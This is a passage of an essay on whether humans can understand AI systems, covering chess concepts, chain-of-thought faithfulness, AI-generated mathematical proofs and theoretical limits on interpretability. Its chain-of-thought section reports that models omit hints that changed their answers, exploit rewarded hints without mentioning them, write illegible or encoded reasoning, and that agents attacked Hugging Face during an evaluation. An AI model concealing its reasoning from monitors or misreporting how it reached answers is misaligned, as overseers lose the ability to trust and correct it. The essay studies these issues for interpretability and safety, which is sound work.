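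People may be able to learn concepts that they lack today. In 1400 no mathematician had the concept of a complex number. Students now learn it at school or university, and can then see why the product of two sums of two squares is itself a sum of two squares. Their brains are much the same as those of people in 1400, but they have definitions, notation and teachers. The concepts that people have now are therefore weak evidence of which ones they could learn. Showing that a concept is alien would require an argument about the fixed limits of the human mind.

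### No common ground?

M. Beatrice Fazi of the University of Sussex doubts that better teaching addresses the real problem. In *Beyond Human* (2021), she argues that human and machine abstractions are incommensurable, meaning that there is no common standard for comparing them. Her example is a handwritten zero. A person might recognise it as an upright oval, while a network detects complex patterns of darker and lighter pixels in grids of numbers. She holds that people would not and could not have arrived at the network's representations themselves.

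Fazi argues that communicating an abstraction requires some common experience, and that people and machines have none. Researchers who try to explain networks usually assume that they can translate a machine's representations into human ones. Fazi suggests that they may find nothing to translate inside a network, because a human representation was never possible.

Chess is a difficult case for this argument. A grandmaster and AlphaZero may have no experience in common, but they share a board, rules and a definition of winning. That was apparently enough for AlphaZero to develop activations from which researchers could predict many human concepts. Fazi could reply that researchers found human concepts because they looked for them. Schut and colleagues similarly criticize earlier research. But their own search began without human labels, and the grandmasters still seem to have learned something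 from what it found.

Fazi's position is also more qualified than the word "incommensurable" suggests. She says that adequate human representations of these procedures do not exist "at present", which leaves open whether people might develop them. She takes the word from the philosophers of science Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, who used it to describe rival scientific theories, and she notes that neither thought it ruled out comparing them. Kuhn also distinguished translating a term from interpreting it, since an outsider can come to understand a term that has no equivalent in their own language.

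The grandmasters' lessons were closer to interpretation in Kuhn's sense. They studied examples rather than translations of the concepts into ordinary chess language, much as the man in the Chinese Room might learn what his symbols mean by living among people who use them. If Fazi claims only that translation often fails, Ayonrinde and Jaburi could agree and remain optimistic. If she means that people can never make some machine abstractions intelligible by any route, she is asserting that alien concepts exist, and a difference in experience does not seem enough to establish that.

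### New words for machine concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary*, John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim (2025) propose coining new words for machine concepts. In the AlphaZero study, Schut and colleagues, including Kim, observe that any description in ordinary language will resemble ideas people already have, so a truly new concept may need its own term. They avoided this problem by teaching the concepts with puzzles.

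Chess players already benefit from having words for concepts. "Zugzwang" describes a position in which a player would be fine if he could pass, but every legal move makes things worse. Once players know the word, they can look for zugzwang, discuss it and use it to explain other ideas. A word for one of AlphaZero's concepts might let a grandmaster teach pupils what he had learned from puzzles.

Naming a concept does little by itself to help people understand it. Somebody could give a name to running total number 2,816 in the Chinese Room, and the man would understand his rulebook no better. A new word becomes useful when people can tell whether it applies to a position they haven't seen, and what would follow if it did. Researchers could check this for a chess concept by comparing people's judgements with the scores from the concept's vector. If people had to consult the network every time,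 they would have learned only the concept's name.

ChessBase reports that the longest win Bourzutschky found with eight pieces and no pawns takes 584 moves. If there is a principle behind moves like these, the tables contain a vast number of examples of it, but somebody would have to recognise the pattern before anyone could give it a useful name.

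## What reasoning models write down

AlphaZero doesn't explain its moves, but a reasoning model may write pages of reasoning before it answers a question. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek's R1, are language models whose training rewards them for working through problems in text. This text, called the chain of thought, is mostly in ordinary words. If it described how the model reached its answer, people might be able to understand the algorithm just by reading it.

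### How the text takes part in the computation

In *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, Kahn (2026) explains how a reasoning model works. A question passes through the network's layers in order, and the last layer yields a token, which the model writes on a "scratch pad". That text then goes back through all the layers to produce the next token, and so on until the model reaches an answer.

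The text is therefore part of the computation. Suppose a small network has to start with 7 and apply one rule twelve times: square the number, add 1 and keep the last two digits. If it has only enough layers to apply the rule four times per pass, it has to write down the number it has reached and continue from there.

| Pass | Starts from | Worked out inside the network | Written down |
|---|---|---|---|
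| 1 | 7 | 50, 1, 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 26, 77, 30 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2, 5, 26 | 77 |

A reader of the chain of thought sees only the last column. Someone who already knows the rule can fill in the gaps, but 5, 1 and 77 would fit many other rules.

Researchers can test whether a model relies on the text it writes by changing the text. If someone replaces the 5 with a 6 before the second pass, a network that relies on the text will answer 30 instead of 77. Lanham and colleagues ran tests of this kind on Claude models, cutting chains of thought short or adding mistakes. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they found the effect on the answer varied a good deal from task to task.

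The gaps are much larger in real models. A thousand-token chain of thought would fill two or three pages, and Mistral Large 4 would do about 98 trillion operations to write it.

### Hints that models use and do not mention

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 Anthropic study, tested whether models write down what influences their answers. The researchers planted hints in multiple-choice questions, such as an expert's supposed opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged it. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25% of the time and R1's 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than the others, so the models were not simply being brief.

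An omission like this can mislead a reader about new cases. Suppose a question asks which planet has the shortest day, the hint suggests Mars, and the model writes a paragraph about the rotation of Mars before choosing it. A reader who trusts the paragraph will expect the model to choose Mars whatever the hint is. But if the hint suggested Venus, the model might write an equally fluent paragraph about Venus. (The answer is Jupiter.)

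These figures cover only the questions on which a hint changed the answer, so they do not mean that 75% of Claude's chains of thought are false. They also depend on how researchers count. Young tried the same six kinds of hint on 12 models with publicly available weights. The models mentioned the hints that changed their answers between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, and R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure for it. Young also found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. It would be unwise to rely on any single percentage, but every model left out some of the hints that had changed its answers.

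Whether a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Young cites an experiment with 445 logic puzzles in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. In a test by Anthropic's researchers, models that had learned in training to exploit hints for a reward mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. Training that rewards only the answer does not reward a model for describing accurately how it got there, which is also a likely cause of Claude's false account of how it adds.

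### Text that people cannot read

Some chains of thought are unreadable. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) describes tests of 14 models. Three of them, R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning, then wrote coherent final responses. The reasoning of Claude models was noticeably more legible. DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained further to make R1, almost never wrote this way, so the cause was probably reinforcement learning, the training that rewards a model for correct answers.

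The models seem to make some use of the strange text. Their accuracy fell sharply when they had to answer using only the legible parts of their reasoning, and they wrote less legibly on harder questions. Yet across many responses to the same question, illegible reasoning had no real correlation with correct answers. Some of the text may be a meaningless by-product of unstable training.

Part of the effect may also come from how a particular provider runs the model. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* reports that rerunning the R1 experiment with the same code but a different provider lowered the average illegibility score from 4.30 to 2.30. No response in the rerun scored above 5, whereas 29.4% had scored above 7 in the original experiment. This makes illegible reasoning weaker evidence for the pessimists. Even if a model does use a private shorthand, people might learn to read it from enough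 examples.

### Reasoning without words

Researchers have also built models that skip the words. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024) introduced a method called Coconut, in which the model feeds its last layer's activations straight back in as the next input instead of first turning them into a token. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) sets out the difference in symbols. An ordinary reasoning model goes from a question x to an answer a through written tokens r:

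x → r → a

A model like Coconut goes through a series of "continuous thoughts", each of which is a long list of numbers with no wording of its own:

x → z₁ → z₂ → … → a

A list of numbers can carry far more information than a token. According to *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025), a token carries about 15 bits, enough to pick one item from a vocabulary of 32,768. A list of 2,560 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, can hold 40,960 bits, or about 2,700 times as much, though a model may use much less of that capacity. A continuous thought can also keep both a left and a right turn in a maze open, whereas a written sentence usually commits the model to one. Anyone following the search then has no sentence to read. They could still record the activations and experiment on them, as researchers did with Haiku, but they would have to work out what the numbers stood for.

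Astra uses a limited version of this idea. Kahn reports that part of it is a "looped" transformer, in which a block of layers receives its own output several times before the model writes anything. If the small network in the table could loop, it might do all twelve rounds and write only 77. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and his colleagues said they had restricted the technique to keep Astra's reasoning legible. But according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra's chains of thought are harder to monitor than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to contain incriminating information.

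### When a model has to write

Tests with planted hints are a poor guide to what models write on hard problems, because a model can follow a hint within a single pass without mentioning it. The network in the table could not get from 7 to 77 without writing something in between. In an ordinary transformer, activations pass only from lower layers to higher ones, so a result from the top layer can return to the bottom only as a token. A model therefore has to write down more steps when a problem needs more of them in succession.

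Some evidence suggests that this makes the text informative. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that reasoning models mention the cues that influence them significantly more often than other language models do. Baker and colleagues, whom Young cites, argue that a chain of thought can be useful for monitoring without matching every internal step. For example, after OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened.

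This argument shows that a model must write something, but not that it must write in plain words. Young mentions an experiment by Roger and Greenblatt in which language models encoded reasoning in text that people could not interpret. For now, it is still probably reasonable to trust a long chain of thought on a hard problem more than a short one on an easy problem.

Even a chain of thought that leaves out nothing important records only one run, like the column of results for Easter 2026. To predict what the model would do with the next question, a reader would need to know how the network chooses each step, and it does so in computation between the tokens that the written text doesn't show.

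### A proof of 200 terabytes

A proof can be valid even if its text is unrelated to how it was found, so people can check it without knowing whether it matches the steps the machine took. Checking a proof, understanding why it works and understanding how a machine found it are separate tasks.

A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The mathematician Ronald Graham had offered a prize for settling whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) showed that this is impossible in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*. As *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) explains, such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825.

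Nobody could try every colouring, since the number of ways to colour 7,825 numbers has 2,356 digits. The solution was to turn the question into logic, with two rules for each triple. For example, at least one of 3, 4 and 5 must be red, and at least one must be blue. If 3 and 4 are red, 5 must be blue, and if 12 is also blue, 13 must be red because 5, 12 and 13 form another triple. When such a chain leads to a contradiction, the program can reject a huge number of colourings at once. Heule and colleagues needed about two days on 800 processor cores.

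The resulting proof takes up almost 200 terabytes. Someone who read 25 characters per second without sleeping would need about 250,000 years to finish it. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes how another team reconstructed the proof as a million cases and checked them with a program that had itself been formally verified. It took 12 minutes to confirm that the cases covered every possibility, and 2,608 days of processor time to confirm that each one was impossible.

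Their check establishes the theorem only if the logical rules describe the original problem correctly. A person has to judge whether they do, which is easy because the rules are so simple. People also understand how the program searches, but the only reason they get for the limit being 7,825 is that every case fails. Chess endgame tables are similar, in that people understand the program that generates them but find the tables themselves baffling.

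### Tymoczko on surveyability

Philosophers were already arguing about such proofs in the 1970s. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, which is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. According to *Proofs Versus Experiments*, the proof has more than a thousand subcases that nobody could practically construct without computer programs.

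The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko responded in 1979 with *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through it and check every step.
2. No mathematician can survey the computer's part of the four-colour proof.
3. Anyone who accepts that part is relying on evidence that the machine and its program work, much as a physicist relies on an instrument.
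4. So people either do not have a proof of the theorem in the traditional sense, or they have changed what they mean by "proof".

The mathematician Swart (1980) replied that it is reasonable to regard all mathematical truths as a priori, or knowable without experience of the world, however people arrive at them. He may be right about the theorem, but Tymoczko was concerned with people's grounds for believing it. A better reply is that traditional proofs also depend on fallible aids, including memory, handwriting and checks by colleagues. Mathematicians can also reduce how much they have to take on trust. They have since translated the four-colour proof into a strict formal language and run it through a proof checker, a program small enough for people to survey even if the proof is not.

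Wolfram's proof is surveyable, but nobody understands it. The four-colour proof isn't surveyable, but a student can understand its plan in an afternoon without checking the individual cases. The plan is to show that the smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one pattern from a long list, and that no such map could contain any of them.

### The manuscripts of October 2026

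On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and most results took about three hours of computing each. Many of the manuscripts come with a version in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks that an argument follows from basic axioms without gaps. The kernel would accept both proofs about sums of two squares, even though only one explains where 2abcd comes from.

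Mathematicians were impressed and dismayed. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that one result would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal", according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. More than two dozen Fields medallists had already warned in an open letter that the rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a mathematician who looked up the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it "straight into the bin". *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026) notes that OpenAI soon withdrew three of a group of manuscripts that had no Lean proofs.

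The result that Kontorovich praised has a quite readable proof. It is a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Human experts worked through the proof within two weeks, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). They had some help, because people had edited this manuscript to make it easier to read. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology, whose techniques the proof partly uses, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Mathematicians had long expected a proof to need new concepts.

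A proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, has been harder to understand. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article, the result spared the number theorist Dongryul Kim some technical difficulties in his own work. But in late November he did not know whether anybody understood the proof, which had not yet passed verification.

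A written proof may differ from the version a computer has checked. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge later found that the solution's Lean version did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, someone who understood the paper would understand an argument that Lean had not checked.

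### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper. The next day, the Lean community certified that the code proves the hypothesis. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

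Torres lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted shortly before, and that the checks addressed:

- Does the formal statement match the informal one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove the stated theorem?
- Does it rely on a bug in Lean's kernel?

Computers can do most of this work. Several versions of the kernel exist in different programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. But people have to judge whether the formal statement matches the theorem, because that requires understanding the theorem.

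This proof is far shorter than the one about Pythagorean triples, and a community could in principle survey it. If each line took ten minutes to check, one person would need more than 300 years without a break. A thousand people working 40 hours a week could finish in about 16 months. Each would have checked a thousandth of the proof and might know as little about the whole as the students who translated Portuguese in the stadium.

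Alpöge admits he does not yet understand all the arguments himself, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* adds that the proof is too long and rough to tell yet whether it contains ideas that will be useful elsewhere. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Torres cites, expects distilling its ideas to take years.

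This is good evidence that nobody understands the proof now, but very weak evidence that nobody could, because researchers had had only days to study it and its building blocks are familiar. According to 72news.ru, Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called it largely a victory for human mathematics because it relies on structures that people created, though she insisted that mathematicians need to know why a result holds as well as that it does. If the proof is hard to understand only because it has so many steps, a shorter proof could fix that, and nobody has yet found a concept in the code that is foreign to human mathematics.

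### How the machine found it

Someone could understand every line of a proof and still not know how a machine came up with it. People know how the Pythagorean triples search worked because they wrote the program. They know much less about how the model produced the October manuscripts. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 of the 372 families, and Free Press Journal describes the summaries as abridged. Outsiders also cannot examine the model's weights.

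The complete chains of thought would help, because they might show which approaches the model tried first, where it abandoned them and when it found that two old techniques fitted together. But they would probably not explain what led the network to combine those techniques. Human mathematicians often cannot explain where their own ideas came from either. Poincaré wrote that the key to one of his discoveries came to him as he stepped onto a bus, while he was thinking about something else.

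OpenAI gave its model roughly 4,000 problems, and the model solved only some of them. A person who understood how it finds proofs should be able to say why it succeeded on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis and failed on problems that experts consider easier, or at least guess which problem it will solve next. Dunn and his colleagues can explain why the quasi-Riemann proof works, but that does not enable them to predict which problem the model will solve next.

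## Mathematical arguments that some programs cannot be understood

A mathematical proof might show that some machines will always be beyond human understanding, which failed attempts to understand them can never show. A theorem by the computer scientist Arthur Charlesworth looks like a candidate. It grew from a question that Yampolskiy (2019) quotes in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*: "If [full human-level intelligence] software can exist, could humans understand it?"

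### Charlesworth's theorem

The theorem concerns halting problems, which are questions about whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Many mathematical questions take this form. *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (Charlesworth, 2014) describes a program of fewer than two dozen lines that searches for positive whole numbers satisfying aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, with n greater than 2, and stops if it finds any. The program never stops, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove this because it amounts to Fermat's Last Theorem.

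Charlesworth defines his terms roughly as follows:

- An agent is any function from natural numbers to natural numbers, where the numbers are codes for questions and answers. It can represent a person, a robot or a whole committee. It need not answer every question, and its answers may be wrong.
- The software, S, is a program that gives verdicts on whether other programs halt. These may also be wrong, and S may sometimes never reach one.
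- The agent gives its proofs in an "adequate" formal system. This contains Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and certain true statements about programs like S. It must not prove anything false about whole numbers.
- An agent can "correctly deduce correctness-related properties" of S if it can prove, for every program P, whether S gives a wrong verdict on P, and can prove what the verdict is whenever the system allows such a proof. It must also be able to prove that everything S outputs is a verdict, and to draw a few simple conclusions from these results.

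The theorem is that any agent who can do all this can also prove that S lacks the agent's own capability. For some program, the agent can prove both the right verdict and that S does not reach it.

Charlesworth's proof constructs that program, S′, out of S itself. S′ asks S whether S′ will halt, and then does the opposite.

| S's verdict on S′ | What S′ does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It halts | Runs forever | S is wrong |
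| It does not halt | Halts | S is wrong |
| No verdict | Runs forever | S has failed to answer |

S never gets S′ right. An agent who knows which row applies can read off what S′ does, and so does better than S.

Suppose S can settle every halting problem that the agent can, perhaps because S is an exact copy of the agent or a superior machine. This case bears on people and advanced AI. The agent cannot do better than S on any halting problem, so by the theorem it cannot correctly deduce S's correctness-related properties.

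Charlesworth turns the theorem into a limit on understanding by borrowing a premise from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who wrote that a person does not really understand something until after "teaching it to a computer". Charlesworth's version, Knuth's Thesis, is that fully understanding a physical phenomenon requires being able to make deductions about a program that accurately simulates it. If the thesis is right, no agent can fully understand itself, because either no program simulates the agent, or one does and the theorem applies to it. Charlesworth takes no position on the thesis and grants that the theorem appears to restrict only an agent's deductive understanding of itself.

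His definition also demands much more than people usually mean by understanding. A child could understand a one-line program that answers "it halts" to every question. But to meet the definition, someone would have to prove, for every program P, whether the one-line program is wrong about P. That would mean settling every halting problem, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no mechanical method can do that. So nobody who works from an ordinary list of axioms could meet the definition even for this program.

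Charlesworth notes that he could greatly reduce the requirement, and his proof needs only one program P, namely S′. This solves the difficulty with the one-line program, since anyone can see that its S′ runs forever and that "it halts" is therefore wrong. But it also shrinks the limit, leaving only that people cannot work out how a machine at least as capable as they are would behave on one specially constructed input.

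A later version of the theorem shows more clearly how narrow the limitation is. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (Charlesworth 2019) shows that for any agent, either no computer program can accurately simulate the agent's answers, or there is a particular halting problem that the agent cannot answer correctly. An informal equivalent is to ask Ann, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" Ann will be wrong whether she answers "yes" or "no", but her friend Ben can say correctly whether she answered "no" once he knows what she said.

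Charlesworth points out that the agent can also be any finite set of people. If the set includes everyone, no outsider like Ben remains to answer the question. Even then, people would understand why they cannot answer it. To conclude that Claude or AlphaZero is beyond human understanding, someone would have to show that it settles every halting problem that people can settle, which nobody has shown, and that being unable to predict it on one contrived input amounts to not understanding it, which seems false.

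### Yampolskiy's wider case

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes the much broader claim that advanced AI is unexplainable, because for some of its decisions nobody could give an explanation that is "both 100% accurate and comprehensible". He also calls it incomprehensible, because no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation of certain decisions. He accepts that a machine that plays tic-tac-toe is explainable, and expects other systems to fall somewhere between explainable and unexplainable.

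His main example is a neural network that approves or refuses mortgages based on a hundred facts about the applicant. An explanation that listed all hundred facts and every weight would be useless. One that mentioned only the two most important facts would be inaccurate, he argues, because the other 98 also contributed and might have changed the result.

But an explanation can leave things out and still be accurate. Suppose an applicant needs a score of 600, her income and debts leave her 80 points short, and the other 98 facts could add at most 30 points in total. Then "she was refused because of her income and debts, and nothing else on the form could have changed that" is short and true. It also tells her what would have to change. If she had been two points short, there might be no short, accurate explanation, because dozens of small facts could each have changed the result. Yampolskiy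 may therefore be right about decisions that were close, but engineers can often find out which ones those are.

Another of his arguments is that a human mind has only a finite number of possible states, so it can never fully understand a mind with many more. This doesn't follow, because understanding a machine doesn't require a separate mental state for each state of the machine. A teacher can explain long multiplication for numbers of any length, even though there are infinitely many such numbers.

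Yampolskiy also uses Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, according to which any consistent and sufficiently powerful list of axioms leaves some true statements about numbers unproved. He reasons that if an AI's decisions correspond to mathematical conjectures and explanations correspond to proofs, then some decisions have no explanation. He admits that a decision and its corresponding conjecture need not be about the same thing. A more serious problem is that the complete record of a program's steps always proves that it gave the answer it did, though there may be no proof that the answer was right. A chess program might make a winning move that nobody can prove to be winning, but people would then lack knowledge about chess rather than about the program.

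He is more persuasive about the limits of individuals. Adults tell a five-year-old that babies come from "a seed from the daddy and an egg from the mommy", and he expects the gap between a superintelligent machine and the cleverest adult to be at least as wide. He suggests that a concept might require an IQ above 250, which nobody has. IQ scores rank people against one another, so it is unclear what that number would mean for a concept. Still, some explanations may well be too hard for anyone to follow alone. The comparison is weaker evidence about what a community can understand, and the five-year-old will understand DNA and fertilisation in ten years.

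### Counting short descriptions

Yampolskiy's most mathematical argument is that an explanation has to be shorter than the system it explains, and that most long strings of digits cannot be shortened. He is right about the strings. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. A description that saves more than 20 bits has at most n − 21 bits, and the number of descriptions that short is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻²¹ = 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ − 1.

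Each description can pick out only one string, so fewer than one string in 2²⁰ (about a million) has a description more than 20 bits shorter than itself. This holds for any language or code chosen beforehand.

To apply this to a neural network, one would have to add that its weights are like a typical string, and they are not. The small network that learned to add modulo 113 has about 227,000 weights. At 32 bits each, they take up about 7.3 million bits. But anyone with the training code and the random seed, the number that determines all the program's random choices, can run the training again and get the same weights. The code can generate the training questions itself, since they are just sums. If it is 6,000 characters long, it takes up 48,000 bits, so this description is about 150 times shorter than the weights. (The same trick would not shorten AlexNet, because its recipe includes 1.2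 million photographs.)

Yet this description, though very short, doesn't explain how the network adds, because the code doesn't show the circles that Nanda and colleagues found. Their account is a good explanation, even though it leaves out most of the bits needed to reconstruct the exact weights. The length of a description is therefore not a measure of how well it explains the network. Yampolskiy's paper quotes a similar warning that two researchers gave in 1998, that the length of a string's shortest description measures its information "but not the complexity to understand" it.

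It is also hard to prove that a particular network has no short description, for a reason the mathematician Gregory Chaitin discovered in the 1970s. Suppose some set of axioms could prove that a certain string has no description shorter than a million bits. A program could then search through every possible proof until it found one like this, and print the string. The program would need only a few pages, so it would be a description of the string much shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. Proofs of this kind are therefore possible only up to a limit that depends on the axioms. Someone might still prove that a network has no short account of some particular form, but people could then look for an account of a different form.

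### Rice's theorem

A short account is of little use if nobody can find it, and a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 seems to make finding one hopeless. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no single method can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it.

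Suppose a method could tell whether any given program gives the right date of Easter for every year. Take any program Q, and write a new program that runs Q, ignores the result, and then works through the twelve lines of the Easter recipe. The new program gives the right dates if and only if Q halts. The method could therefore tell whether any program halts, which Turing had shown to be impossible. Symons and Horner (2019), in *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*, discuss what this kind of limit means for engineers who want to be certain that their software is reliable.

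Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but it does not rule out understanding a particular program. People can prove, for example, that the twelve lines are correct. If all human reasoning amounts to one fixed method, there are questions about some programs that people will never settle. But they might still understand those programs quite well. A mathematician in 1900 could have understood every line of a program that searches for exceptions to Fermat's Last Theorem, and known exactly what it was for, without knowing whether it would ever stop.

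Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't apply to a network like AlexNet. AlexNet always finishes after a fixed number of operations, and there are only finitely many photographs of the size it accepts, so a computer could in principle answer any question about its behaviour by trying them all. But the number of such photographs has more than 360,000 digits, so trying them all would take far too long.

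Programmers avoid much of the difficulty by writing programs that are easy to check. In the online discussion *Limitations and Evolution* (2006), one programmer argued that code should "not just be correct, but obviously correct", and that code that takes a lot of analysis to verify is faulty for that reason alone. Nobody applies this standard to a neural network's weights during training.

### How hard is it to find a circuit?

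Researchers who study trained networks often look for a circuit, a part of the network responsible for some behaviour. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham examined how much computation this search requires.

One version of the problem is to find the smallest set of neurons that gives the same answer as the whole network to a particular input when all the other neurons are off. In a network with 512 neurons, there are about 10¹⁵⁴ sets to choose from. Adolfi and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-hard, so a method that always solved it quickly could also be used to solve thousands of other difficult problems quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Many other versions are just as hard, and some remain hard even if an approximate answer is enough.

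Less ambitious searches can be fast. Suppose a researcher puts the 512 neurons in order and switches them off from the left. The network gives its usual answer with none off, but not with all of them off. She first tests it with half of them off. If the answer is unchanged, she tries three quarters, and otherwise one quarter, and she keeps halving the range in this way. After nine tests she has a circuit that works but would fail if she also switched off the next neuron. This circuit may be far larger than the smallest one that works.

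Results of this kind limit computers as well as people, so they apply to a whole community, unlike Yampolskiy's argument about IQ. But they concern the worst case. Mathematicians typically prove that a problem is NP-hard by showing that some networks have difficult puzzles built into them, and networks that learn from photographs or text may be much easier. Deciding whether a long list of logical rules can all be satisfied is the standard example of an NP-hard problem, yet a computer program settled one such case, the problem about Pythagorean triples, by exploiting the structure of its list.

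A conclusion about real systems would require showing that trained networks are typically hard to analyse. Cryptographers study programs that people deliberately build to resist analysis, so hard cases can exist, but networks are not trained to do so. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes automated methods meant to find circuits with provable guarantees in real networks. A circuit that is hard to find may still be easy to understand once found, as in the network that adds by angles.

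### Does every striking pattern have a reason?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that looks for mathematical ways to explain neural networks, has proposed a more hopeful conjecture. The conjecture starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it.

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* gives the example of prime numbers. Apart from 2, every prime leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4. Below 100, 13 primes leave remainder 3 and 11 leave remainder 1, and primes with remainder 3 stay ahead most of the time as the count continues, although one might expect the two kinds to be equally common. Mathematicians have a good idea of why this happens, but the proof the paper mentions assumes strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

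ARC's formal version is about reversible circuits, which apply a series of simple logical operations to a string of bits and never turn two different inputs into the same output. (These are circuits in the engineer's sense, not parts of a neural network.) Suppose the string has 30 bits. Then 1,048,576 inputs end in ten zeros. If the outputs were effectively random, about one in 1,024 of these inputs, or about 1,024 in total, would produce an output that also ends in ten zeros. If none did, that would be an outrageous coincidence, with a chance of roughly 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

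Some circuits have this property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that only flips the last bit turns every input ending in zeros into an output ending in 1. ARC conjectures that every circuit with the property has it for some reason. More exactly, it conjectures that there is a fast checking program that takes a circuit and a piece of advice. Some reasonably short advice would make the checker accept any given circuit with the property, but for 99% of random circuits no advice would.

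ARC only asks that the advice point to something that sets the circuit apart from nearly all random ones. The advice does not have to prove that the circuit has the property, which matters because computer scientists generally doubt that every true statement of the form "no input does this" has a short proof.

Nobody has proved or disproved the conjecture. Eric Neyman of ARC reports that in experiments with small circuits that had the property, the reason was immediately obvious, though reasons would presumably be easiest to see in small circuits. A convincing counterexample would be hard to produce, because anyone who could show that a large circuit had the property would probably have found a reason for it. Neyman replies that someone could still prove that every checker must miss some circuit, without identifying one.

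The conjecture allows for coincidences that happen by chance. Jacob Hilton, also of ARC, explains that if it takes 10 bits to specify a possibility that should occur 1% of the time, about 10 examples should turn up among the 1,024 possibilities, and none of them needs an explanation. A sceptic's note, *refuting NCP*, suggests that the principle should hold for many "squishy systems", roughly those with a shorter description, but not in general. If so, it could still hold for most trained networks even if it is false for circuits in general.

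In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) relate the conjecture more closely to neural networks. We can call a pattern in a network surprising only if we know what a random network would do. They prove that very wide random networks give nearly independent outputs for different inputs exactly when the function each neuron applies to its summed input is nonlinear and averages zero over a standard normal distribution. The common function that replaces negative numbers with zero averages about 0.4, so it fails this test, but subtracting that average makes it pass. With a function that passes, a very wide random network would not have a strong pattern in its outputs by default.

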